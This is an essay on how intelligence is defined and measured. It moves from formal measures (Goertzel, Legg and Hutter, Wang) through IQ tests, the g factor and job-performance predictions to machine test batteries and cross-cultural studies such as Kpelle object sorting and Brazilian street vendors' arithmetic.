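If both agents in the table use the same resources on every task and the street has weight 0.8, the person's shares are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a breadth of 0.47 bits. The chess program's breadth is zero. An agent that is equally good at every task may still not have the highest breadth. One that scored 0.2 on the street and 0.8 at chess would have equal shares and a breadth of 1 bit, the maximum for two tasks, because the street's higher weight offsets the lower score there.

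### Does choosing the weights solve the problem?

An examiner who wants to compare delivery robots in Leeds can list the streets and tasks, weight them by how often they come up, and get a ranking that doesn't depend on a reference machine, which solves one part of the problem. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a related point about AIXI. Agents that start with knowledge of the Earth will do better on Earth than AIXI, and nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car that AIXI controlled. Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving, so which of them is more intelligent depends on how much weight driving gets.

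Someone still has to justify the weights when the purpose isn't so narrow. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) proposed judging the simplicity of goals and environments by how easily agents with bodies can communicate them to each other, which he called the Embodied Communication Prior. This might give different results from counting bits. For example, a program that simulated the lace and fingers in tying a shoelace would be long, but a parent can show a child how to do it in a few minutes. Goertzel hoped to avoid both excessive mathematical generality and excessive focus on humans. But what is easy to communicate depends on the community's bodies and senses, so dolphins would produce different weights.

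Goertzel doesn't regard this dependence as a flaw. Goertzel and Monroe argue in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that any intelligence with limited resources will combine general principles with structures that reflect the tasks and environments in which it arose. If they are right, no real agent is equally suited to every world, and a measure that treated all worlds alike would miss much of what makes real agents effective.

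More recent work has also moved towards relative measures. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) compares systems by whether they perform above a threshold on a chosen set of tasks, and leaves aside whether intelligence can be defined relative to all possible tasks. It emphasizes systems that keep becoming more general by exploring new environments. Such a system would eventually overtake any system that had stopped improving, so its starting level would matter less. The choice of tasks would still matter, because the system has to improve at something.

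A different approach drops the weights and ranks agents by the opponents they can beat. Hibbard suggested a contest in which agents try to predict a sequence while a competitor tries to defeat them. Agents rank higher if they can beat competitors whose running times grow faster. Researchers have since kept the general idea but worked out several alternatives to Hibbard's measure of growth, which they consider somewhat arbitrary. The alternatives rank agents differently, so an examiner who avoids choosing weights has to choose a measure of growth instead.

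Goertzel's revision therefore still requires a choice, but a better one, because people can argue with evidence about which situations an animal or a machine really meets, whereas no observation could show that one universal Turing machine is the right one. The drawback is that agents from very different worlds can no longer be compared on a single scale. His formulas remain largely a way of stating ideas precisely. In *Toward a General Theory of Feasible General Intelligence* (2011), he acknowledged that he had proved no deep theorems with them, and said he hadn't taken the time to explore them with full mathematical rigour.

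### Should limited resources be part of the definition?

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Goertzel's efficient version divides success by the resources used, whereas Wang treats scarcity as the condition that makes intelligence necessary.

Legg and Hutter object that adding resource limits to the definition is either superfluous or wrong. If the limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent already faces them. If they aren't, someone might one day build a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person does, and few people would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Legg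 and Hutter care about efficiency, but they treat how much intelligence an agent gets from its resources as a separate question. Their measure already favours agents that learn from few examples.

The rat example is a good argument against dividing by resources, but the claim that limits are unnecessary is weaker. For a version of the measure that discounts later rewards, Leike and Hutter prove that a program can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's first actions in a stored table and then repeating a single action forever. Nobody could build a useful table, because it would need an entry for every possible history. Only a limit on resources, which the formula doesn't include, prevents such a program from ranking near the top.

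These positions lead to very different judgments of AIXI. It scores highest on Legg and Hutter's scale. But the more closely a program approximated AIXI, the more computing it would need, so its efficient pragmatic general intelligence would fall towards zero. For Wang, AIXI wouldn't count as intelligent, because it always has enough resources.

Wang also separates intelligence from the ability to solve problems. His online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, contrasts intelligent systems with "instinctive" ones, whose responses stay the same whatever they experience. On a graph of problem-solving ability over time, an instinctive system's line is flat, however high, and the slope of an adaptive system's line indicates its intelligence. In people, ability and intelligence usually go together, because babies start with similar abilities and adults have had to learn most of what they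 can do. A computer can be excellent at a task as soon as it is switched on, so one day's results can't show whether it learned anything. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

The slope can't be a complete measure of intelligence, because it falls to zero when there is nothing left to learn. The animal that has learned where to find food after a storm is no less intelligent than it was in its first week. To see whether it could still adapt, an examiner would have to keep changing the problem, and would again have to decide which changes to include.

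On unpredictability, Wang is closer to Goertzel than to Legg and Hutter. He argues that an instinctive system is more stable and efficient if its environment never changes or changes predictably, and that flexibility can then only make things worse. If the environment changes unpredictably, the instinctive system's knowledge goes out of date, while an adaptive system has some chance as long as the changes aren't too fast or too radical. He cites David Hume's argument that past experience can't guarantee anything about the future, and concludes that an intelligent system tries to adapt but won't always succeed.

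### Predicting well and profiting from it

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, looks for a definition that allows fair comparisons between people and AI systems. He judges six candidates by four criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used for clarifying vague concepts: similarity to the ordinary meaning, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it would not resemble the ordinary meaning. Chen also warns that a definition is imprecise if it relies heavily on words such as "broad" and "complex". The definition "achieving complex goals in complex environments" has this problem unless someone defines it mathematically.

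The candidate definitions were IQ scores, complex problem-solving, maximising reward, adapting to the environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. Chen thought prediction had high explanatory power and was practical to test, but failed to explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour. His "Extended Predictive Hypothesis" therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and the ability to benefit from those predictions, which he calls "gainability".

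The food in the valley shows why both parts matter. An animal that knew exactly where the food would be but always went to site A would predict perfectly but eat only half the time. An insect born with the right rule would eat as well as any learner without necessarily predicting anything. Universal intelligence covers only the eating, because V depends on rewards and not on predictions that the agent doesn't use. Measuring prediction and benefit separately would help an examiner see why an agent failed. The test would still need weights, because its designers would have to decide which events the agent should predict and what counts as a benefit.

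Leike and Hutter's results give Chen's division some independent support. Predictors recover from a poor choice of reference machine after a limited number of mistakes, but agents may not. AIXI with a dogmatic prior would learn to predict the rewards of its own routine correctly, but might never find out how much more reward it could get by doing something else.

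## What do IQ-style tests measure, and what do they leave out?

Anyone who applies Goertzel's definition or Legg and Hutter's has to decide how much weight to give each environment. IQ test makers handle this practically. They set many kinds of short problems, add up the results, and defend the total by showing what it correlates with. These correlations are real, and any criticism of the tests has to start by accepting them.

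### The correlations behind g

In 1904 Charles Spearman compared students' marks in several subjects and found that every correlation was positive. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann reproduce his table in *Problem-Solving and Intelligence*. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Even the ability to tell musical pitches apart, which classics lessons don't teach, correlated at 0.66 with classics.

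Modern tests give lower but equally consistent correlations. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) puts the average correlation between different mental abilities at 0.45 to 0.50. With a correlation of 0.5, the best guess for someone who does better than 84% of people on a vocabulary test is that she will do better than about 69% on a spatial test. The general factor, g, accounts for 35 to 50% of the variation in scores on a typical battery of tests, and narrower abilities and measurement error account for the rest.

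Psychologists disagree about what produces the correlations. Some suspect a single cause, such as how fast the brain processes information. Others prefer a network model, in which vocabulary, reasoning and other narrow skills influence one another and no common cause is needed. Gignac and Szodorai describe a relevant study by Schmiedek and colleagues, which suggests that abilities rise and fall together to some extent within one person. In the study, 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions over six months. When a person's working memory was better than usual, their memory for events tended to be better too, although these correlations were weaker than those found by comparing different people.

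The psychologist Arthur Jensen, who did much to revive interest in g, thought it was a mistake to call g a mental process. A process can be studied in one person, whereas g appears only in the differences among people. If everyone had identical abilities, there would be no g to find, however clever they were. Goertzel's definition of intelligence and Legg and Hutter's, by contrast, apply to a single agent without comparing it with others.

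IQ scores are also precise by the standards of psychology. The total scores of the major individual tests have a reliability of about 0.95 or more, where 1 would mean no random error. At 0.95, the typical error is 15 × √(1 − 0.95), or about 3.4 points. A person who scores 110 therefore probably has a true score between 103 and 117.

### What scores predict

Scores predict success at school quite well, but Gignac and Szodorai note that intelligence and academic achievement share less than half of their variation, which means a correlation below about 0.7. Correlations for job training are similar. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, cite a correlation of 0.55 across ten US Navy training schools with 26,097 trainees. In another military study, with 224,048 cases, the armed forces' entry test had a correlation of 0.44 with final grades.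 Both figures include statistical corrections.

Researchers disagree much more about how well scores predict job performance. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation at 0.51, and most of the field relied on that number for two decades. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, put it at 0.31 after correcting what they considered a mistake, and at 0.23 after considering newer data. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) reports 0.22 for studies from this century.

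The size of the correlation between test scores and job performance matters to an employer. Suppose both follow bell curves, and an applicant's test score is in the top half. With a correlation of 0.51, the chance that the applicant's performance will also be in the top half is 67%. With 0.31 it is 60%, and with 0.22 it is 57%. With no correlation it would be 50%.

Researchers reach all these estimates by making two corrections to a smaller raw correlation. In one set of studies in Cucina and Hayes's reply, the raw correlation between tests of quantitative reasoning and supervisors' ratings was 0.198. Two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, and correcting for this unreliability raises the figure to 0.255. The other correction is for range restriction. If a firm hires only high scorers, its employees' scores are bunched together, which makes the test look less useful than it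 was for choosing among applicants. Similarly, height hardly predicts success among professional basketball players, because they are nearly all tall. Correcting for range restriction raises the figure again, to 0.313.

Sackett and colleagues accept the formula for range restriction but object to how researchers have used it. The size of the correction comes from studies that tested applicants and then followed the ones who were hired. But about 80% of studies tested people who already had the job, and employers had usually chosen them for reasons other than their test scores. Their scores would be much less bunched together, so the same correction is too large for them.

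*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* disputes this, arguing that the corrections are appropriate for current employees as well. Cucina and Hayes cite older research in which the raw correlation was 0.23 in studies that followed applicants and 0.21 in studies of current employees, which suggests that scores were about equally bunched in both. Sackett's group answers in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that it favours correction wherever the necessary information exists, but that the original studies often don't report how the employees were chosen. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) have since published another defence of the tests, *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

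Some of the disagreement is about what counts as doing a job well. Cucina and Hayes find correlations with supervisors' ratings much like Sackett's lower ones. But for performance in simulations of the work, the correlation with quantitative reasoning is 0.47 before any correction and 0.62 after both corrections. In Project A, a large US Army study, mental ability correlated at only 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, but at 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency. The proficiency score was partly based on a written test, which could have raised its correlation with mental ability, but scores on hands-on tests of military tasks also correlated at 0.44 with the entry test and at 0.55 with combinations of aptitude tests.

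IQ-style scores therefore seem to predict fairly well whether people can do a task when asked, but much less well how their boss will rate them. A boss's rating may reflect effort, tact and a sense of what needs doing, which would count as intelligence under Goertzel's definition if they help an agent achieve its goals. It also reflects favouritism and what the boss happened to see. The low correlation with ratings is weak evidence that the tests miss something important about intelligence, because nobody knows how much of the gap comes from flaws in the ratings.

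### Gottfredson on complexity

Linda Gottfredson has the best-known explanation of why one score should matter in so many settings. In *g Theory*, she describes g as a general capacity for processing information, or for "catching on" and "figuring out what to do". She holds that having more of it helps more as tasks become more complex.

She reached this view by studying jobs instead of people. In 1977, as a new PhD, she was testing the common assumption among sociologists that intelligence helps people get good jobs but not perform well in them. She collected data on the duties and requirements of many occupations and ran a factor analysis on these attributes, much as Spearman had on students' marks. The jobs differed mainly in how much difficult mental processing they required. She concluded that higher g gives people a bigger edge when a task must be done correctly, when it involves complex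 information, and when they have to do it on their own.

If Gottfredson is right, the falling estimates for job performance are puzzling. Cucina and Hayes point out that work has probably become more complex since the 1970s, as knowledge work has replaced factory jobs, so the correlation ought to have risen. They treat this as a reason to distrust the new estimates. The mismatch could also mean that supervisors' ratings of complex work are especially inaccurate, or that complexity matters less than Gottfredson thinks.

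Gottfredson's account is close to Goertzel's short definition of intelligence, achieving complex goals in complex environments, but the two use "complex" slightly differently. A long tax return requires a lot of mental processing, but its rules don't change while someone fills it in. An emergency ward is both complex and unpredictable. Jobs near the top of Gottfredson's hierarchy often have both features, and her occupational data don't separate them. A high g might help people cope with unpredictability as well as with large amounts of information, but a correlation between g and job complexity can't establish that.

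Gottfredson also stresses that the tests measure the best a person can do, and she thinks many people routinely work below that level. Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between intelligence and how much people typically engage in intellectual activity. A brilliant person who never bothers to think would still score well on an IQ test, but would count as less intelligent under a definition based on achieving goals.

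### Problems that stay still

A typical item in Raven's matrices is a grid of nine cells with the last one missing. In the example that Hambrick and colleagues work through, the cells contain large shapes and small black triangles. Each row has one of each large shape. The triangles gain a column with each step to the right and a row with each step down, so the missing cell must have three rows and three columns of triangles. Only one of the answer choices has this arrangement. The test-taker finds it by guessing at rules and checking them against the grid.

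This is a search for patterns, and the marking favours simple ones, as it does with the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Legg and Hutter's polynomial, which continues the series with 58 instead of 10, can be rewritten as

2k + c(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4), with c = 2.

The long term is zero for the first four numbers, but it makes the fifth 10 + 24c. If c = 1/24, the fifth number is 11, and other values of c can produce any other number. An examiner who accepts only 10 therefore rewards the search for short descriptions, which is part of intelligence in both Goertzel's account and Legg and Hutter's.

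On the test, though, the series stops there. In a real environment the next number would arrive, and if it was 58, the person would have to notice that the rule had failed and look for a better one. An IQ test also supplies the goal and all the information needed to reach it. Hambrick and colleagues call such problems well-structured, as opposed to ill-structured ones, such as planning for retirement, where people have to work out both what they want and how to get it.

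In Goertzel's model, the environment's next state depends on the agent's previous state, but on a printed test, question 12 is the same whatever the answer to question 11 was. Some computerised tests choose a harder question after a correct answer, but they do so to measure ability more efficiently. The change in difficulty doesn't give the test-taker any information that would help with the next problem.

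Goertzel's own criticism is that most IQ problems call for one fixed set of strategies for managing one's thinking and one fixed set of mental procedures, for analogy, logic and spatial reasoning. People who already have both have a large advantage. He borrows the distinction between managing one's thinking and carrying out procedures from Sternberg, in *Intelligence and Mind* (1993), the chapter of *Structure of Intelligence* that contains his definition. Managing includes choosing a strategy and deciding how long to spend on each part of a problem. To complete "lawyer is to client as doctor is to", for example, the solver carries out a procedure of recalling how lawyers and clients are related, then searching memory for something related to a doctor in the same way.

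He then conceded that, between the overall strategy and the basic procedures, a good test-taker needs "a great deal of insight" to improvise a method for the puzzle at hand. Someone may know all about rotating shapes and counting triangles but still have to see that a particular grid requires counting by columns. This weakens the criticism, because it means the tests do measure improvisation, though within a small and familiar range of materials. They do so only if the puzzles are new to the person. Gignac and Szodorai quote earlier researchers who warned that with extensive practice on Raven's problems, the improvised part would become routine.

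Hambrick and colleagues defend the tests on broader grounds. They regard all mental activity as problem-solving, even reading the word "red" when it is printed in green, and conclude that the ability to solve problems is the essence of intelligence. This claim is so broad that it is hard to dispute, but it also doesn't help much in judging a test. If every mental task is a problem, then every test measures problem-solving, and it is still unclear which problems a test should include.

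Goertzel had no replacement for IQ tests. In *intelligence*, a 2002 mailing list message, he said his definition was "not easily attached to an IQ test", because mathematical measures of complexity tend to depend on universal Turing machines.

### Running a town and a tailor's shop

If static problems leave out something important, people with high IQs should often do badly when they have to manage a system that responds to them. German psychologists began to investigate this in the 1970s. In the most famous experiment, Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues had volunteers run Lohhausen, a simulated small town with about 2,000 interconnected variables, for ten simulated years. The volunteers had to decide for themselves what counted as success for the town. How well they did had little to do with their intelligence test scores, and many researchers concluded that the tests missed the abilities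 that matter in complicated situations.

Noisy measurement could also explain the weak correlation between IQ and success at running the town, because noise in either measure shrinks the observed correlation. Each volunteer governed the town only once, so one unlucky decision early on could ruin the result. Suppose the true correlation was 0.6, and the reliability was 0.95 for the IQ test and 0.3 for the town score. The observed correlation would then average 0.6 × √(0.95 × 0.3), or about 0.32, and in a small group of volunteers it could easily come out near zero.

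Later simulations were simpler. In Tailorshop, the subject runs a clothing company for twelve simulated months, setting prices, wages and advertising, and sees the effects a month later. Knowing something about business probably helps. MicroDYN, a series of tasks that last about five minutes each, avoids this by using made-up or uninformative labels. In one task, the subject coaches a handball team with several unfamiliar training methods. A sensible way to start is to use one method at a time and see what it changes, such as the power of the players' throws. After working out the connections, the subject combines the methods to reach a target set by the examiner.

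A meta-analysis of 47 studies by Stadler and colleagues (2015), summarised by Hambrick and colleagues, found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and performance on complex problem-solving tasks. That leaves more than 80% of the variation in performance unexplained. For tasks that use several small systems, as MicroDYN does, the correlation was 0.72 after correction for unreliability, which leaves a little under half unexplained. Because even the corrected correlations were below 1, Stadler and colleagues concluded that complex problem solving and intelligence are distinct.

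The simulations may not measure much beyond general intelligence. In a study of 227 German university students, MicroDYN and a similar task called MicroFIN correlated with the general factor at 0.60 and 0.55, about the same as the average for all the tests. The two tasks also had something in common beyond the general factor, but this could simply be that they work in similar ways. They improved predictions of students' grades when the researchers measured intelligence only by reasoning with figures, but not when they used a full battery of intelligence tests. Among 560 secondary-school pupils in Luxembourg, the correlation between performance on the simulations and school achievement fell from 0.39 to 0.15 after researchers controlled for reasoning ability.

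Hambrick and colleagues would like to see a more demanding study that extracts one general factor from many ordinary tests and another from many different simulations, then correlates the two. They expect a very high correlation.

The criticism that IQ tests leave out action and feedback has turned out to be weaker than it sounds, because people who are good at matrices are usually good at exploring small systems too. But MicroDYN is much more predictable than a New York street. Its rules don't change, the examiner sets the goal, and a careful subject can discover nearly everything about it in a few minutes. Lohhausen was much closer to the kind of environment Goertzel had in mind, but it was also much harder to score. School grades aren't an ideal measure either, since schoolwork also consists largely of fixed problems with known answers.

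### Testing how people learn

Dynamic testing tries more directly to measure what static tests leave out. The examiner gives a test, teaches the subject how to approach that kind of problem, and tests again. In another version, the examiner gives a graded series of hints and records how many the subject needs. The idea owes much to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that what a child can do with help is as informative as what the child can do alone. Reuven Feuerstein developed it into a practical method in Israel.

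Suppose two children each solve 8 of 20 matrix problems. After half an hour of teaching, one solves 16 and the other 9. A static test would have given them the same score, although one was evidently much more ready to learn. Measuring the gain resembles Pei Wang's approach, which judges intelligence by the slope of improvement rather than the starting level.

The trouble is that gains are hard to measure accurately, because each one contains the errors of two tests. If both tests have the same spread of scores,

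reliability of the gain = (r − c) / (1 − c),

where r is the reliability of each test and c is the correlation between them. With r = 0.9 and c = 0.8, the gain has a reliability of only 0.5. Half of the variation in gains would then be noise, even though each test is good by itself. A child who starts with 18 out of 20 also has little room to improve, and some examiners are better teachers than others.

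A large gain can also come from a trick that works on only one kind of problem. Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who practised repeating strings of digits. A typical adult can repeat about seven. After about 250 hours, one student could repeat 68 and the other 82, and the first reached 106 after another 350 hours. But this kind of training hardly transfers to other tasks. In one experiment, people who had improved their memory for digits were no better with letters. A dynamic test therefore needs a second set of problems that look different from the ones the examiner taught.

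Ordinary IQ-style batteries test some kinds of learning. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a widely used classification of mental abilities, includes learning efficiency among its 17 broad abilities. Some batteries ask people to memorise which name belongs to which face, or to retell a short story straight away and again 40 minutes later. These tasks measure how well someone stores new information, but they are a weaker measure of whether someone can learn a better way to solve a problem, which an agent needs to do when its old methods stop working.

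### When a machine takes the test

In 2003 the computer scientists Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a small program to take IQ tests. It recognised common types of question and applied a routine to each, and on several published tests it scored close to the human average. Nobody thought it was as intelligent as an average person, because it could do nothing else.

The psychologist Douglas Detterman later proposed IQ tests as a challenge for machines such as IBM's quiz-playing Watson. Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo replied in 2012 that the tests were not for machines, at least not yet, and cited the small program as evidence. Test-makers choose questions that distinguish among people, so they assume, rather than test, the many abilities that nearly everyone has, such as recognising a face or following a conversation.

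Matrix problems are useful for testing people because people who solve them tend to be good at many other things. That correlation may not hold for a program, which could solve matrix problems without being good at those other things.

Chen adds several problems with testing more recent systems. Developers who want a high score can train a program on each part of the test separately, without making it more capable in general. A model may also have seen similar questions in its training data, which is now so extensive that this is hard to check. A model trained on material from the test could score higher than one that is better at everything else. Finally, a rise in IQ from 50 to 55 looks trivial on the human scale but might be a large step for a machine.

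Gignac and Szodorai distinguish intelligence from achievement and expertise. They define intelligence as the greatest capacity to achieve a novel goal, through perception and thought in people and through algorithms in machines. Achievement is success in a particular field after instruction or practice, and expertise is exceptional mastery of it. On this view, the student who could repeat 106 digits had become an expert without becoming more intelligent. They argue that AI systems trained on the content of a test demonstrate achievement when they pass it. In early 2024, they concluded that AI systems of the time had shown stronger evidence of achievement and expertise than of intelligence.

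They also criticise Goertzel for not distinguishing new goals from familiar ones when he writes of "complex goals". The criticism is fair, and his emphasis on unpredictability doesn't fully answer it. A trading program could be trained for years in one unpredictable market and still fail in any other. But novelty comes in degrees. Most schoolchildren have seen a number series before they take an IQ test, and they aren't disqualified for it. To apply the distinction to a model trained on much of the internet, an examiner would need to know how closely a question resembled anything in the training data, and how much resemblance makes a question familiar.

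Gignac and Szodorai suggest using Spearman's method to look for general intelligence in machines. Researchers would give many tests to many AI systems and see whether the results correlated. But a general factor could appear simply because some developers have more data and computing power than others. Their systems might do better on every test even if each skill had to be trained separately. And the method would show only that the systems differ along a common dimension, not that any one of them could deal with new kinds of problems.

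### Human test batteries for language models

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious attempt so far to give machines a human-style test battery. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measure it in ten areas from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory and processing speed. Each area is worth 10%, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. They scored two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, and found that AI systems of the time could solve roughly half of the tasks, many of which people find simple.

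The profile of results is more informative than the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the framework a major improvement on narrow rankings but objects to adding up the area scores with equal weights. His example is a system that scores 90% for processing speed and 0% for storing long-term memories. Its speed earns 9 points towards AGI, although it can't retain anything new between sessions. Reynolds says many models were in that position in 2025 and worked around it by processing very long texts at once or looking things up in an external store.

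By the same arithmetic, a system with perfect marks in nine areas and no long-term memory would score 90%, but multiplying the ten marks together and taking the tenth root would give it zero. That seems too harsh for some gaps, such as an inability to hear, but reasonable for memory, because an agent that forgets everything each evening can't learn over a month what usually happens on a street. Designers of human tests rarely face this choice, because people who reason very well but can't form memories are extremely rare.

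*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) asks whether the adapted tests measure the same thing in machines as in people. Recalling seven digits indicates something about a person's working memory, but a language model has its whole input available at once, so the same result might mean something different. It is also unclear how to make test conditions comparable when one model has access to tools or gets more careful instructions than another. Decades of research on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model can't settle these questions, because the subjects were human. That research also didn't determine how to adapt the tasks to machines, how to weight them, or what total score should count as AGI, so Hendrycks and colleagues made those choices themselves.

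The framework also leaves out autonomous agency, which means pursuing goals over time without step-by-step direction. A system could in principle reach 100% just by answering an examiner's questions. The examiner would then know that it matched an educated adult on the tests, but not what it would do in an environment that kept changing.

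## Can one test compare people from different cultures?

Any test draws its problems from some environments and leaves out others. In Goertzel's pragmatic measure, choosing the problems means choosing how much weight each environment gets. An examiner who sets vocabulary questions, number series and grids of printed shapes gives nearly all the weight to situations that resemble a classroom. This does little harm when the test-takers all went to similar schools, but it matters much more when one is an accountant in Aberdeen and another grows rice in Liberia. They deal with different problems every day and may not agree on what a good answer should achieve.

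In 1977 an anthropologist complained that psychologists showed little awareness that their measures might be "full of our cultural biases". The Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition (1979) quoted the remark in *What is cultural about crosscultural* and added that it left "bias" poorly specified. Experiments in Africa, Asia and the Americas show more precisely what can go wrong.

### The knife and the orange

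In the 1960s Michael Cole, John Gay, Joseph Glick and Donald Sharp studied learning and reasoning among the Kpelle, a rice-farming people in Liberia. Goertzel's *Structure of Intelligence* retells their most famous result. The researchers asked Kpelle adults to sort twenty familiar objects into groups. Western adults tend to put knives with forks and spoons, but the Kpelle put a knife with an orange, as Western children often do. When the researchers asked how a stupid person would sort the objects, the Kpelle sorted them like Western adults. Goertzel concludes that each culture considers the other's intelligent answer stupid.

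The story is usually traced to an account that Glick published in 1975. Glick describes farmers who sorted objects into ten pairs that are used together, and who often volunteered that a wise man would do it that way. An exasperated experimenter finally asked how a fool would do it, and got four neat piles, with foods in one and tools in another. Glick doesn't say how many people answered like this, so the story is more anecdotal than the retellings suggest. Still, even a few such answers show that someone can know how to sort by category and prefer not to, and an examiner who marked only the first attempt would wrongly conclude that they couldn't.

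A more systematic experiment casts doubt on whether the Kpelle generally prefer to sort by use. Sylvia Scribner gave Kpelle adults and children 25 common objects, including foods, clothes and hunting tools (Cole and Scribner, 1974, *Culture and Thought*). She chose objects that people could group either by kind or by use. For example, someone sorting by use could put a needle and scissors with a shirt, because sewing tools make clothes. Each person kept sorting until they made the same groups twice in a row.

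Adults with no schooling mostly sorted by category if they had cash jobs or lived in a village on a road. Farmers in a village five hours from the nearest road sorted by category much less. Scribner required at least three objects in a group, which ruled out pairs like the knife and the orange and may have pushed people towards categories. But the differences among the villages show that the Kpelle don't have a single way of sorting.

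School made the clearest difference to how people explained their sorting. High-school students gave reasons such as "these are clothes", while 70% of the remote villagers gave reasons unrelated to the objects, such as "my sense told me to do it this way". An examiner who marked explanations would rank the road villagers far below the students, although the two groups sorted the objects in much the same way.

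The examiner also has to know which categories the test-takers use. In *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking*, Cole, Gay and colleagues (1971) point out that an Osage child who classes an eagle as a land animal is right by Osage standards, though an English-speaking American child would be wrong to do so. In their early memory experiments, they couldn't tell whether Kpelle subjects were using no categories or different ones from those the researchers expected. They therefore had John Kellemu, who grew up in a Kpelle town, ask elders how they sorted things into kinds. Even the elders' categories overlapped. A banana was a town thing because it was food, and a forest thing because it grew on a tree in the forest.

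### Rice, triangles and cattle

The materials can change the result as much as the instructions do. Cole and Scribner report an experiment in which rice farmers from the Mano, another Liberian people, sorted cards showing triangles and squares and then had to find a second way to sort them. The farmers did worse than local schoolchildren. Other Mano farmers sorted eight bowls of rice that differed in bowl size, type of rice and whether the rice was polished. They found a second way to sort the bowls about as well as the schoolchildren did with the cards.

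The rice was both familiar and real rather than drawn, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered. *Culture and Thought* describes another experiment that separates them better. Scottish and Zambian schoolchildren sorted four vehicles and four animals, either as toys or as photographs. With photographs, the Scottish children were much better at dividing the two main groups into smaller ones without prompting, but there was no difference with toys. On a picture test, the Scottish children would have seemed better at classification, largely because of their experience with pictures.

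Schooling can matter more than age in how well people sort abstract cards. In rural Yucatan, 17% of first-grade pupils sorted cards consistently by colour, shape or number, compared with 84% of sixth-grade pupils. Teenagers with at most three years of schooling averaged 37%, lower than the 47% for third-grade pupils aged 9 or 10. Among these teenagers, the figure was 52% for those with two or three years of school and considerably lower for those with less. Families who kept their children in school may have differed in other ways, so schooling may not explain the entire gap. In Europe or the United States, a researcher could easily have attributed the whole difference between grades to age, because nearly every twelve-year-old there has had more schooling than nearly every six-year-old.

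Performance on memory tests also depends on what people are trying to do. In one of Cole and colleagues' experiments, Kpelle subjects heard a list of twenty items five times and repeated as many as they could after each reading. They remembered 7.0 items on average after the first reading and only 8.8 after the fifth, a smaller improvement than Americans usually make. American students also tend to recall foods together and tools together, but the Kpelle subjects didn't. Arthur Jensen took such grouping as evidence of conceptual thinking, and its absence as a sign that people lacked the concepts.

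Scribner (1974) reports that children who don't spontaneously group the items on a memory list will do so if the examiner asks for the items one category at a time. Cole and colleagues found similar changes among adults who couldn't read. Both groups knew the categories but didn't think to use them to memorise the list. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported that a Swazi boy in southern Africa remembered a spoken message about as well as an English child would, but that a cowherd recalled the previous year's cattle sales with surprising accuracy. The cowherd had barely been involved in the sales, but cattle mattered a great deal to the Swazi.

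### Bears in the far north

Alexander Luria, a Soviet psychologist, tested reasoning in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in 1931 and 1932, while the Soviet government was rapidly introducing schools and collective farms. In his best-known problem, he told people that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there are. People with a little schooling usually said "white". Many villagers with no schooling declined to answer, because they had never been to Novaya Zemlya and thought Luria should ask someone who had. They did better when the problem concerned something familiar, such as where cotton grows.

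Luria concluded that schooling and collective work had changed the way people reasoned. Another reading is that the villagers reasoned well about a different question. Children learn in school that a test-taker has to accept the examiner's statements as true and ignore everything else. The villagers refused to vouch for something they hadn't seen, as a good witness in court would. In Goertzel's terms, the villagers and Luria were maximising different functions.

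Luria's groups had only dozens of people, and he didn't publish the full results until the 1970s. Researchers have since found the same pattern among adults without schooling in Liberia and Mexico, so the refusals are well established. The second reading also has experimental support. In 2005 Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris reported that Brazilian adults without schooling reasoned more accurately from unfamiliar statements when the experimenter said the statements were about a distant planet. This made it clear that local knowledge didn't apply, without changing the logic.

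### Arithmetic at the market

A boy of about twelve is looking after a stall in Recife, Brazil, where coconuts cost 35 each. A customer wants ten. The boy works out that three cost 105 and six cost 210, adds another three to get 315, and adds one more to get 350. He doesn't use the rule of adding a zero to multiply by ten.

Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann's *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (1985) compared the arithmetic young street vendors did at work with school arithmetic. Posing as customers, the researchers asked the vendors 63 questions, and they got 98% right. Later the researchers gave the same children written problems with the same numbers and operations. The children got 74% of the word problems right and 37% of the bare calculations. An IQ test's arithmetic questions would have resembled the written problems.

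The widely taught finding that children can calculate well at work but poorly on school problems long depended on very few people. One study had only five children, and *Untapped math skills of working children in India* notes that a similar Brazilian study in 1993 had 16 and the largest had 50. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, have now tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all did complex calculations correctly at work, but they did poorly on the simple abstract problems that schools teach.

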